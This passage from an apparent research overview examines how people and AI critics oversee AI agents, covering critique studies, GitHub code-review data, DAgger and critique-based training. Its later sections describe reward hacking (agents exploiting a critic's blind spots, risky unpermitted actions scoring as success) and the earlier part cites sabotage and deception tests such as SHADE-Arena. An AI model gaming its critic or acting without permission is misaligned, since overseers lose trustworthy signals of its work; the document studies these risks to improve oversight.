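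Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI split each question into smaller ones. The AI proposed answers to all of them, and people had to answer the ones it was unsure about. This helped with some questions about long texts, but the final answer was wrong in all 17 deception cases. The AI had divided up the content of the conversations and left out the question that mattered. For a conversation about gardening, its questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. A person can answer every question on such a list carefully and still miss the problem, so overseers should see the original question as well as the critic's version of it.

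The potential gain from combining people and AI was modest in this study. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions used to test combinations. Routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

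Yet people and the AI noticed different things. On SHADE-Arena, one of the deception tests, which covers whether an agent is sabotaging its task, people were better at spotting familiar kinds of fraud, such as manipulation on social media. GPT-5-mini was better at finding sabotage within routine operations, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. This pattern comes from reading a limited number of cases, and the participants weren't experts, but it suggests that a system could divide the work between people and AI by type of threat instead of by the AI's confidence.

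### Warnings, bonuses and judging first

Warning people that the critic makes mistakes is the simplest remedy, but it wasn't enough in a study by Jain and colleagues. Raters still over-relied on the AI, even though the warnings appeared in the instructions and again on the screen beside its output. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so the warnings may have helped a little.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't stop them from over-relying on the AI either. In a separate test, raters could double their pay for the session by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unassisted raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, which suggests they tried harder. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unassisted raters on those sentences. A well-argued critique can therefore persuade even people who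 are making an effort, so laziness isn't the only cause of over-reliance.

Another option is to make people judge the work before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. Judging first should help most with mistakes that people would not have made without the critique. The traveller who has already noted that the 11 am flight lands on time will probably check if the critique says it doesn't.

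Reviewers who must form their own opinion of a 200-step run before reading the critique lose much of the time it would have saved them. They may also defend their first answer against a correct critique, and so rely on it too little. A compromise is to ask for a first judgement only on high-stakes actions and on a random sample of the rest. CriticGPT's reviewers worked in the opposite order, with its comments already in the form when they started. An experiment could show reviewers those comments only after they had written their own, and count how many invented bugs remained.

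### Two opposed critiques

If a single persuasive argument causes over-reliance, an argument for the other side might prevent it. Researchers call this idea debate, and Jain and colleagues tested a simple version of it. Raters saw two cases written by the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each case included evidence, reasoning and a verdict.

Raters no longer did worse when the AI was wrong, but they also stopped doing better when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of people without help, though the difference could be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that many of them ignored the arguments. They had twice as much text to read as in the next longest form of help, and the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides.

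Xu and colleagues' study also gave people two alternative suggestions, and people tended to favour whichever came first. In McAleese and colleagues' programming experiment, a critique of both solutions didn't help people choose between them. None of these studies included a full debate, in which each side can answer the other. According to Jain and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped when the AI has information the judge lacks, such as a text only the AI has read, but has otherwise made little difference.

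An overseer often hasn't read the agent's whole trajectory, so two critics could each quote her the steps that support their side. If they disagree about a flight's arrival time, though, the airline's record would help her more than their arguments.

### Critiquing the critique

A second AI could also check the critique before the person sees it. This assumes, as Saunders and colleagues state explicitly, that evaluating a critique is easier than evaluating the original work. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. If a critique is too difficult for a person to evaluate, another critic can point out its faults, and so on. Researchers call this recursive critique.

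Both OpenAI systems included a limited way of assessing the AI's critiques. Saunders and colleagues' model scored its own critiques for helpfulness, and the software listed the highest-scoring ones first. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT generate many critiques, then used a second model to choose between them. By adjusting how much this selection favoured longer critiques, they could catch more bugs, but the critiques then also included more invented ones. They don't know which balance is best for human reviewers.

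Using a second critic as a separate check could reduce the share of false objections a person sees. To take invented numbers, suppose the first critic raises 100 objections, 30 of them false, and the second removes 80% of the false ones but also 10% of the true ones. The person then sees 6 false objections and 63 true ones, so the false share falls from 30% to about 9%. If the second critic shares the first one's blind spots and removes only 20% of the false objections, the false share is still about 28%, and the person still loses 7 true objections.

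A second critic could also make over-reliance worse, because an objection that has survived a check looks more trustworthy. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people were misled most clearly when something supported the verdict. McAleese and colleagues describe their critic as only the first step of a recursive method and say they don't know when a further step would be useful. To find out, researchers could show reviewers the same critiques with and without a second critic's comments, and measure accuracy separately for true and false objections.

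## Code review, where both channels already operate

Programmers already get feedback from both AI critics and people on the same piece of work, and much of it is public. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, a programmer or a coding agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. The pull request page shows which lines the change adds and removes, with a description of its purpose. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, approve the change or request revisions. Someone with authority over the project then merges the change into the main version of the code or closes the request without merging.

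Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request to fix a login error. A minute later, a review model comments that the new code crashes when the username is empty, and proposes an extra check. That afternoon, a maintainer asks why the agent also changed the password rules, and tells it to undo that part. The agent can act on both comments, so these are parallel channels, but they aren't fully independent because the maintainer can read the model's comment before she writes her own. She also usually decides whether to merge the change. The critics inside coding agents such as Jules review the code earlier, before the user sees it.

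### Who reviews agents' work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts who commented on 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. It also compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both. The table gives shares of all pull requests, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Who reviewed | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
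|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| AI and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Both channels therefore commented on about one in eight agent-written pull requests, and on 31.1% (4,034 of 12,975) of those that had any review. The paper's text gives the latter share as 40.34%, but that must be a misprint because the three shares would then add up to 109%.

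In projects where both agents and people wrote code, people took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about 30% of the human-written ones. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Many of these instructions were light corrections. The remaining comments weren't all careful review either, because Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "looks good to me" in the same category as detailed criticism. They also counted a silent approval as no review, so people may have looked at more of the code than the table shows.

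AI review is less common outside popular projects. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests. The true share may be higher, since they could only detect AI reviewers that left a recognisable signature.

In 84% of the AI-reviewed cases, a reviewer came from the same product as the author, as when GitHub's Copilot reviews its own code. Such a reviewer may share the author's blind spots, although one product can use different models for writing and reviewing. Three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared wrote more comments on their own pull requests than on other products'. These three therefore don't seem to review their own work more leniently, but comment counts can't show which bugs they missed.

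### Is human review increasing?

People seem to be checking more of what agents write. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mainly analyses what programmers say about code review, but it also tracks pull requests in 2,860 projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026.

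That looks like a dramatic change from the first table, where 84% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. However, the two studies count different things. (Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects, and a rough measure of popularity.)

| | Duma and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests counted | All, merged or not | Merged only |
| Projects | At least 100 stars | At least 10 stars, with both agent and human authors |
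| Period of agent-written work | Up to July 2025 | May 2025 to February 2026 |
| Agent-written, no human review | 84%, or 70% in projects with both kinds of author | Over 50%, falling to about 12% |
| Human-written, no human review | 69% in projects with both kinds of author | About 14%, roughly constant |

The last row shows that time can't explain most of the difference. The rate for human-written code barely changed in Agarwal and colleagues' data, yet the two studies' figures for it differ by 55 percentage points. Treating the 84% and the 12% as part of one trend would therefore be misleading. The fall from over 50% to 12% is better evidence because the same team measured it in the same way throughout.

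It is less clear that these reviews were independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that, averaged over projects, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests involved no one but the person who had opened them, usually by asking the agent for the change. Someone else took part in only 25.4%, compared with 48.0% for human-written code. But if the agent is counted as the author, the person who asked for the change is an independent reviewer, and the share with independent review rises to 65.5%, higher than for human-written code.

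Individual reviewers may also be looking less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest reviews to 0.79 in the latest.

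Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. They may have been tiring of agents' pull requests, as people do with approval prompts, or the agents may have been producing better code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to tell which. Their result is compatible with the falling no-review rate, since more pull requests can get a human review while each review becomes less thorough.

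### What each channel says

AI and human reviewers also comment on different things. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 discussions attached to specific lines of code in 300 projects and used a language model to classify the opening comments. Over 95% of the AI comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. About half of the human comments suggested improvements, but people also asked what the code was meant to do, in 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agent-written code. Another 4% to 6% of human comments shared project knowledge, for example by pointing to an existing file to follow.

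AI reviewers rarely asked questions. On human-written code, 88% of their comments named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31% of human comments. Going straight to a fix is efficient when the fault is visible in the code, but a question such as "Why did you remove this?" is more useful when the code does something unexpected on purpose.

Discussions between people and coding agents could also waste time. In one case, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't open one, and the discussion ran to 16 messages. On average, discussions that a person started about agent-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code.

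### Which suggestions developers adopt

Reviewers on GitHub can attach replacement code to a comment, which the code's author can accept with a click. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Differences in topic don't explain the gap, since it was almost as large for suggestions about defects alone (16.7% and 53.7%).

Projects adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and about 14,500 of the 25,673 from human reviewers, so the two channels contributed almost equally to the code. But people had to read and reject many more AI suggestions. AI reviewers made about five unadopted suggestions for each adopted one, while human reviewers made fewer than one.

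To find out why projects didn't use the AI suggestions, Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had received a reply:

- 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code.
- 24.0% led someone to make a different fix.
- 16.4% were unnecessary, often because the code already handled the problem.
- 11.2% received a reply saying that someone had fixed the problem, but no matching change.
- 10.2% went against the developer's preferred approach.

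Most of the rest were left for later. When developers chose a different solution, the critic had probably still found a real problem, so adoption is a poor measure of whether a critique was right. If these replies were typical, about 20% of all AI suggestions led to a different fix, which is more than the share that projects adopted. They may not be typical, because most comments by AI reviewers received no reply.

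Adoption can also overstate quality, because a developer who trusts the reviewer too much may accept a bad suggestion, which then counts as a success. Zhong and colleagues looked for side effects by measuring the code before and after each of 8,985 adopted suggestions. One measure was cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program; each extra "if" adds one. Total complexity fell by an average of 0.063 per human suggestion and rose by 0.044 per AI suggestion. The number of lines rose by 0.087 per human suggestion and 0.241 per AI suggestion.

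These effects are small. AI suggestions added about one path for every 23 adopted and one line for every four adopted. Extra complexity isn't necessarily bad, since the check for an empty username would add a path but prevent a crash. These measures can't show whether the code ended up with more or fewer bugs.

About 97% of the discussions concerned human-written code, so the adoption rates mostly measure how people respond to AI reviewers and are little evidence of how a coding agent responds. The data end in November 2025, and newer reviewers may make better suggestions.

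### Merge rates

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares the outcomes of agent-written pull requests after different kinds of review. The study started with 3,109 pull requests that had review comments. Its main comparison uses the 2,456 where reviewers commented without formally approving the change or requesting revisions, because AI reviewers working alone never did either.

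| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Mixed, more AI reviewers | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Mixed, equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Mixed, more human reviewers | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The merge rate was 23 percentage points lower for pull requests reviewed only by AI than for those reviewed only by people. Adding AI comments to human ones made no clear difference. Among pull requests that had been merged or closed, the merge rate was 77% with mixed review, 76% with human-only review and 56% with AI-only review. When open pull requests are included, the three mixed groups together had a merge rate of 63.3%, slightly below human-only review, because more of their pull requests were still open.

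Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the low merge rate after AI-only review to unhelpful comments. They searched the comments on the 98 closed AI-only pull requests for words that indicate serious problems, such as crashes or security flaws. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained such words. But they didn't search the comments on the AI-only pull requests that projects merged. Those may have had just as many unhelpful comments. If so, unhelpful comments wouldn't explain why projects closed the others.

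### Why the gap may not be causal

If agents' work succeeds more often when people review it, the review may not be the cause, because people choose what to review and may choose the better work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. The practitioners were more willing to review an AI-written change if it had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. Without these, they were more likely to postpone or reject it. An automatic reviewer can comment even on changes that people have decided to ignore.

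This kind of selection could produce the whole gap. Suppose half of 1,000 pull requests are strong and half are weak, and projects merge 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones, whoever reviews them. An AI reviewer comments on all of them, while people comment on 70% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones. Projects then merge 65% of the pull requests with human comments and 45% of those with only AI comments, a 20-point gap even though review had no effect.

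People may also give more attention to important changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This could bias the comparison in the other direction if important changes are harder to get right.

The AI-only group also included security scanners among its "reviewers", one of which had commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests. Since a scanner normally comments when it detects a possible vulnerability, its comments may be a sign of worse code. The groups may also differ in their coding agents and projects, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that merge rates vary between agents.

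*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a second study by Zhong's team, covered 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. In projects that had adopted AI review gradually, AI agents were 1.4 times as likely to take part in reviews of new features as in reviews of other changes.

In that study, reviews that an AI agent started were faster than human-only reviews in two of the three groups of projects, but they had more warning signs of poor review. The main warning sign was that one reviewer had handled at least half of an author's pull requests. This happens automatically when a project runs the same AI reviewer on every pull request, so it is weak evidence that the reviews were worse.

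Merge rate doesn't measure quality either. If 60 of 100 changes are sound, a project with a perfect reviewer merges 60, while one whose reviewer approves everything merges 100. A lower merge rate after AI review could in principle mean that the AI correctly identified bad code.

Merge rates affect the adoption figures too, because Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the project merged the pull request. Dividing the adoption rates by the merge rates for AI-only and human-only review gives 37% for AI suggestions and 83% for human ones. This is only a rough check, because the adoption and merge rates come from different samples, but it suggests that the difference in merge rates explains only part of the adoption gap.

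### A fairer comparison

Random assignment would remove the selection problem. A project could assign each new agent-written pull request to AI review, human review, both or neither, balancing the groups by coding agent and type of change. Researchers would have to compare the groups as assigned, including pull requests whose human review never happened, because dropping those would bring the selection problem back.

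Programmers who didn't know which review a change had received could then inspect every final version before release. They would protect users from unreviewed code and count the remaining faults, which would measure the outcome better than whether a change was merged. Researchers could also plant bugs in some of the changes, as OpenAI did to train CriticGPT, so they would know what each kind of review had missed.

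If review caused the 23-point difference in merge rates, a study with about 70 pull requests in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. A busy project could collect that many quickly. Detecting a difference in serious bugs would take far more pull requests, because such bugs are rarer.

A test using existing records may take less work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found notices that CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, posted when it reached its usage limit. Researchers could compare pull requests submitted just before the limit was reached with those submitted just after, since developers probably didn't time their submissions around it. But projects reach these limits when they are busy, so human reviewers may also have been short of time, and the comparison would need to account for how many pull requests were waiting.

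## Training on critique and corrections

When the traveller types "No night flights, please", she fixes only that booking. To change how the agent treats later customers, a developer has to turn her feedback into training examples. Each example pairs the record of a run, up to some step, with what the agent should write next.

Behaviour cloning trains an agent to produce the action an expert took at each step of a task. If the expert never makes the agent's mistakes, the agent gets no examples of how to recover from them.

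### The DAgger loop

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game. The program copied a human player, whose laps were all much alike. It kept falling off the track, and training it on more of the player's laps didn't help.

Their solution is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

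1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on those runs.
2. The learner does the task itself and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels every situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The software adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new learner on the whole collection.
5. The loop repeats from step 2, and the developers keep the version that performs best in validation.

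A flight-booking agent might search only for direct flights, which a good travel clerk would never do, so behaviour cloning on the clerk's searches gives the agent no example of what to do next. In DAgger, the clerk sees the agent's incomplete search and labels it with the right next action, which is to search again for one-stop flights.

With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. In a second test, on a Mario game, a program trained only on expert runs often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The program trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

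Ross and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the probability of a mistake at each step, measured in situations from the expert's runs. The learner has T chances to make a mistake, and each one can spoil up to T steps by taking it somewhere unfamiliar. The extra cost of behaviour cloning can therefore be as high as

T²ε

With DAgger, the limit is roughly

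uTε

where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In a 50-step task with ε at 1%, behaviour cloning could spoil up to 25 steps on average. If an expert could repair any mistake at a cost of two steps, the limit with DAgger would be about one. But u is large for a mistake that nobody can undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, and then the guarantee may be no better than for behaviour cloning.

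DAgger needs a lot of labels. Each lap produced about 1,000, so 15 laps produced about 15,000. At the program's rate of five labels per second, a player with a joystick could supply those in under an hour. If a person needed a minute to read an LLM agent's situation and write the right action, 15,000 labels would take 250 hours.

Developers therefore often use a stronger model as the expert. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small coding agents this way in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. The stronger model labelled every step. It also carried out some steps itself, because a weak agent working alone often fails too early to reach useful situations, but it did so less as training went on.

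Agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained with DAgger solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. That was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative, in which the agent worked alone and learned to match a stronger model's word probabilities. DAgger also did better than copying the stronger model's successful runs.

In another version, Li, Qiang and colleagues had the agent work alone up to some step, then had the stronger model finish the task. This resembles a human takeover, and it also worked better than copying expert runs. Human takeovers could provide similar training data, but only for the steps the person carries out. If the person didn't intervene earlier, that doesn't mean they would have taken the same steps as the agent.

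### Training on the reason for a correction

If the expert replaces the 3 pm flight with the 11 am one, the agent learns which flight to book but not why. Zeng and colleagues tested whether an agent learns more when the training example includes the reason.

The method starts like DAgger. The agent attempts each training task 16 times, and a critic, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every step. In the customer-service tasks, the critic is given the conversation, the company's policy and the available tools. It is also given information the agent can't see: the reference actions, the scoring criteria, the customer's scenario and sometimes part of the database.

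The critic decides whether the step matters to the outcome and whether it was a mistake. Judging importance keeps it from flagging nearly everything. If the step was a mistake, the critic writes a one-sentence critique and the action the agent should have taken. It writes from the agent's point of view so that the text can be used directly as a training target.

The example then keeps the mistake in view. Its input contains the run so far, the agent's wrong action and a message that a coach has flagged that action. The target is the critique followed by the corrected action. For the $460 flight, it might be "I proposed a fare above the customer's $400 limit", followed by an offer of the 11 am flight. When the agent's action was right, the target is simply that action. Training minimises

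L = −Σ w(q, y) · log π(y | q)

where q is the input, y the target, and π(y | q) the probability that the agent writes y after reading q. The weight w is 1 for mistakes and 0.1 for correct steps. Raising the weight on correct steps to 0.5 lowered success by 7.2 points for one model and 5.6 for another, probably because the agent then mostly learned to repeat itself.

After training, the agent works without a critic. The table compares this method with three simpler ones that use the same runs and critic. WebShop is the simulated shop from earlier sections.

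| Task and agent | Untrained | Critique only | Corrected action, mistake removed | Corrected action, mistake kept | Critique and corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 42.6% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 46.6% |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 52.1% |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 69.4% |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 59.3% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
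| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 60.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% | 65.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 59.5% | 59.2% | 58.0% | 62.6% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 57.9% | 61.0% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 54.8% | 31.6% | 37.1% | 58.9% |

Training on both the critique and the corrected action beat training on the corrected action alone in all eight rows, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Without the last row, the average falls to 5.6. Keeping the mistake in view accounts for only 1.3 of the 8.4 points, and the critique accounts for the rest.

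Agents trained only on critiques of flagged steps did better than agents trained only on the correct actions for those steps. One explanation is that a critique such as "I didn't compare the fare with the limit" applies to many situations, while a corrected action fits only one. Critiques may also help because they are longer. The loss adds up over every word, so a longer target gives the flagged steps more influence on training.

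The customer-service scores come from only 60 test tasks, so a gap of two or three points in a single row could be chance. The gaps are in the same direction in all eight rows, which is better evidence than any single gap.

Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller agents to copy Gemma 4 31B's own runs. In WebShop, their success rates fell below their untrained scores, to between 15% and 19%, because they kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. DAgger addresses this kind of failure. In customer service, however, copying slightly beat critique training for two of the three agents, and a mixture of both kinds of data worked best for those two.

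Repeating the loop with fresh runs improved all four agents in WebShop, by 5.3 points on average. In customer service, it improved two agents and made two worse. Gemma 4 31B, which was learning from its own critiques, dropped the most, by 4 points.

### What the critic has to know

A live booking system has no list of reference actions. To test how much the critic depended on them, Zeng and colleagues had it review the same customer-service runs again with only the conversation, the policy and the tools.

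| What the critic saw | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, untrained agent | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |
| Only what the agent could see | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Also the reference actions, scoring criteria and customer's scenario | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |

Without the extra information, success fell by 7.5 points on average, though the critiques still improved all three agents. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions with very short ones lowered success by only 2.7 points. A critic therefore benefits more from knowing the task than from detailed instructions for reviewing it.

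The test removed the answers and the customer's scenario together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Of the two, a real user could supply only the scenario. Zeng and colleagues suggest training on user feedback directly, but they haven't tried it. The traveller's "No night flights, please" would fit their format well as the explanation before the corrected booking.

A critic with information the agent lacks can also teach the wrong lesson. If it writes "I offered a night flight although the customer dislikes them", the agent learns to act on a preference it couldn't see, when it should learn to ask about departure times. The instructions for the WebShop critic partly guard against this by requiring the critic to justify every objection from what the agent could see on the screen.

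### Learning from a user's edits

People also give feedback when they edit an agent's work for their own purposes. If the agent drafts a traveller's complaint to an airline and she cuts two polite paragraphs before sending it, the system has both versions without asking her for anything.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) infers a preference, such as "short and direct", from a user's edits to an agent's drafts. The agent then uses that preference in later drafts. The paper's algorithm, CIPHER, did better than the methods it was compared with on two interactive tasks. GPT-4 played the user in both, and the paper leaves tests with real people to future work. Real people may edit less consistently, or fix only the worst sentence because they are in a hurry.

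Their method doesn't fine-tune the model, which has advantages for personal preferences. If the system stores a preference in words, the traveller can read and correct it. For example, if an agent wrongly infers "prefers early departures" from her choice of the 11 am flight, it could show her that note, and she could change it to "no overnight flights". A wrong inference in a model's parameters is much harder to find and fix. Fine-tuning a shared model on her choice could also make it recommend daytime flights to customers who would rather save $45.

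When many people make the same kind of edit, their edits can still help train a shared model. Each one provides a comparison in which the edited version is better than the original, at least for that user.

### A critic trained on what users keep

Human behaviour can also train the critic instead of the agent. The OpenHands critic learned from 150,290 pieces of work by coding agents, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared it finished. Wang and colleagues scored each piece by how much of its code survived:

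survival = lines still present in the final merged change / lines the agent wrote

They could calculate this for only 4,266 of the pieces, or about 3%, because most couldn't be traced to a particular code change. To use the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 label every piece with 24 features. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as insufficient testing, and two describe technical failures. The other nine describe the user's next message, if there was one, so a request to undo the work also became a training label. o3 never saw whether the code had survived.

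The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, then learned to predict both survival and the features. In general form, it minimises

L = L_survival + λ · L_features

where the software computes L_survival only for the pieces with a known outcome, and λ sets how much the AI's labels count. The trained critic takes about one second to score a piece of work, compared with 17 seconds for o3 to label it.

A critic trained only on benchmark problems did slightly worse than guessing at predicting what users would keep, with an AUROC of 0.45 compared to 0.5 for guessing. Training on survival alone raised the AUROC to 0.65, and adding the features raised it to 0.69.

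However, the AI-labelled features helped the critic predict human behaviour only when success meant that all the code survived. The AUROC was 0.54 when success meant that at least half survived, and 0.51 when the critic predicted the exact share.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training data for a coding agent. They fine-tuned the same model on three equally large sets of past work and tested it on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

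| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Random selection | 46.2% |
| Work the critic scored highest | 47.8% |
| Work whose code fully survived | 50.4% |

Training on work selected by the critic solved only six more problems than no training, a difference that could be chance. Training on work selected by what users had kept solved 19 more. A critic can score work that has no known outcome, but here its predictions were much less useful for selecting training data than the outcomes were.

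### Mixing human and AI labels

Developers often train a reward model, which gives each answer or action a score and serves as the goal for later training. It usually learns from comparisons. For a request x, somebody decides that y⁺ is better than y⁻, and the model learns scores r that agree. With labels from both people and an AI, the loss can be written as

L = w_H · L_H + w_A · L_A

where w_H and w_A are the weights on human and AI labels, and each source's loss is an average over its n comparisons:

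L_source = −(1/n) · Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability that the first option is better.

The weights matter most when the sources disagree systematically. As an illustration, take comparisons between a daytime flight and a slightly cheaper night flight. People choose the daytime flight 80% of the time, but the AI labeller chooses it only 10% of the time because it cares mainly about price. If such comparisons are equally common in both sets, the loss is lowest when the reward model's probability for the daytime flight is

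(0.8 · w_H + 0.1 · w_A) / (w_H + w_A)

With 1,000 human labels, 20,000 AI labels and equal weight on every label, only 13% of the labels go against night flights. The reward model would score night flights well above the alternative, even though most people don't prefer them. To reverse this, human labels need more than 57% of the total weight, so each one has to count about 27 times as much as an AI label.

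But a single weight for each source is crude. The same setting would let human mistakes outweigh the AI's judgment on whether a fare is under $400, which the AI can check almost perfectly. It is better to weight the sources by type of question, or not to ask people about fares.

Tan and colleagues' principle for choosing questions for peer reviewers also suggests that people should spend their time on labels that are likely to differ from the AI's and would change what the agent does. To find topics where this happens, developers could have people and the AI label the same small random sample. Collecting human labels only where the AI is uncertain would miss its confident errors, as routing by confidence does.

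Even well-chosen weights can't satisfy everyone. A reward model that correctly learns that 80% of people prefer daytime flights still gives the wrong answer for the other 20%, unless it has information about the individual.

### When the agent learns to please the critic

An agent trained to earn high scores from a critic can learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. For example, if the critic of a travel-booking agent checks fares but not departure times, the agent will learn to book more cheap night flights, and its scores will rise while travellers become less happy.

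The OpenHands results include a mild version of this problem. In the test described earlier, the critic picks the best of several attempts at a programming problem, and a random pick succeeds about 58% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran the same test with critics trained in other ways.

| How the critic was trained | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark problems only | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
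| Exact survival and features | 53.6% | 47.5% | 45.6% |
| Survival only | 65.3% | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| Full survival and features | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |

More choice helped the last critic, but it made the first two worse. Random errors can't explain why they did worse than chance. If a critic's score is the true quality v plus an error e, the score and the quality move together according to

Var(v) + Cov(v, e)

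If a critic's errors are unrelated to quality, the second term is zero and selection still helps a little. Selection hurts only if the errors favour worse attempts strongly enough to outweigh the first term. These critics had apparently learned to favour some feature that was more common in failed attempts.

Training an agent on the critic's scores could make this worse, because the agent could learn new behaviour that scores well, rather than only supplying a few attempts for the critic to score. Wang and colleagues warn of this risk, called reward hacking, but they didn't train an agent directly on the critic's scores. Iterative refinement in OpenHands also lets the agent try repeatedly to raise its score, up to ten times if the user allows it.

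An agent trained with a critic like this might learn to aim only for code that users keep, which would give it little reason to ask before it deletes a file. In the real-world data, work in which the agent had taken risky actions without permission was 5 percentage points more likely to count as a success. Incomplete work was about as likely to succeed as complete work, although on benchmarks it was 21 percentage points less likely. Users may have finished the code themselves, or the AI's labels may be wrong.

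A critic can also become less reliable when the agent changes. When choosing among four attempts, the critic trained only on survival did 7.0 points better than random choice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 8.1 points worse for Claude Opus 4.5. The version with features improved both by a few points. Training also changes an agent, so the critic needs new human labels on the new agent's runs, for the same reason that DAgger's expert has to label the learner's own mistakes.

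The experiments by Zeng and colleagues carry a related risk. Gemma 4 31B wrote the critiques, played the customer and judged part of the result. Much of the score came from checking the final database, which is hard to influence through wording, but the agents may also have learned which wording gets a favorable response from Gemma. Tests with a different simulated customer, or with real people, would show how much of the gain remains.

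### Careless approvals as training data

People can also produce flawed training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that careless oversight could reinforce itself. A tired overseer might approve a plan because it sounds fluent, and the developers count her approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer less careful, so her approvals become worse training data.

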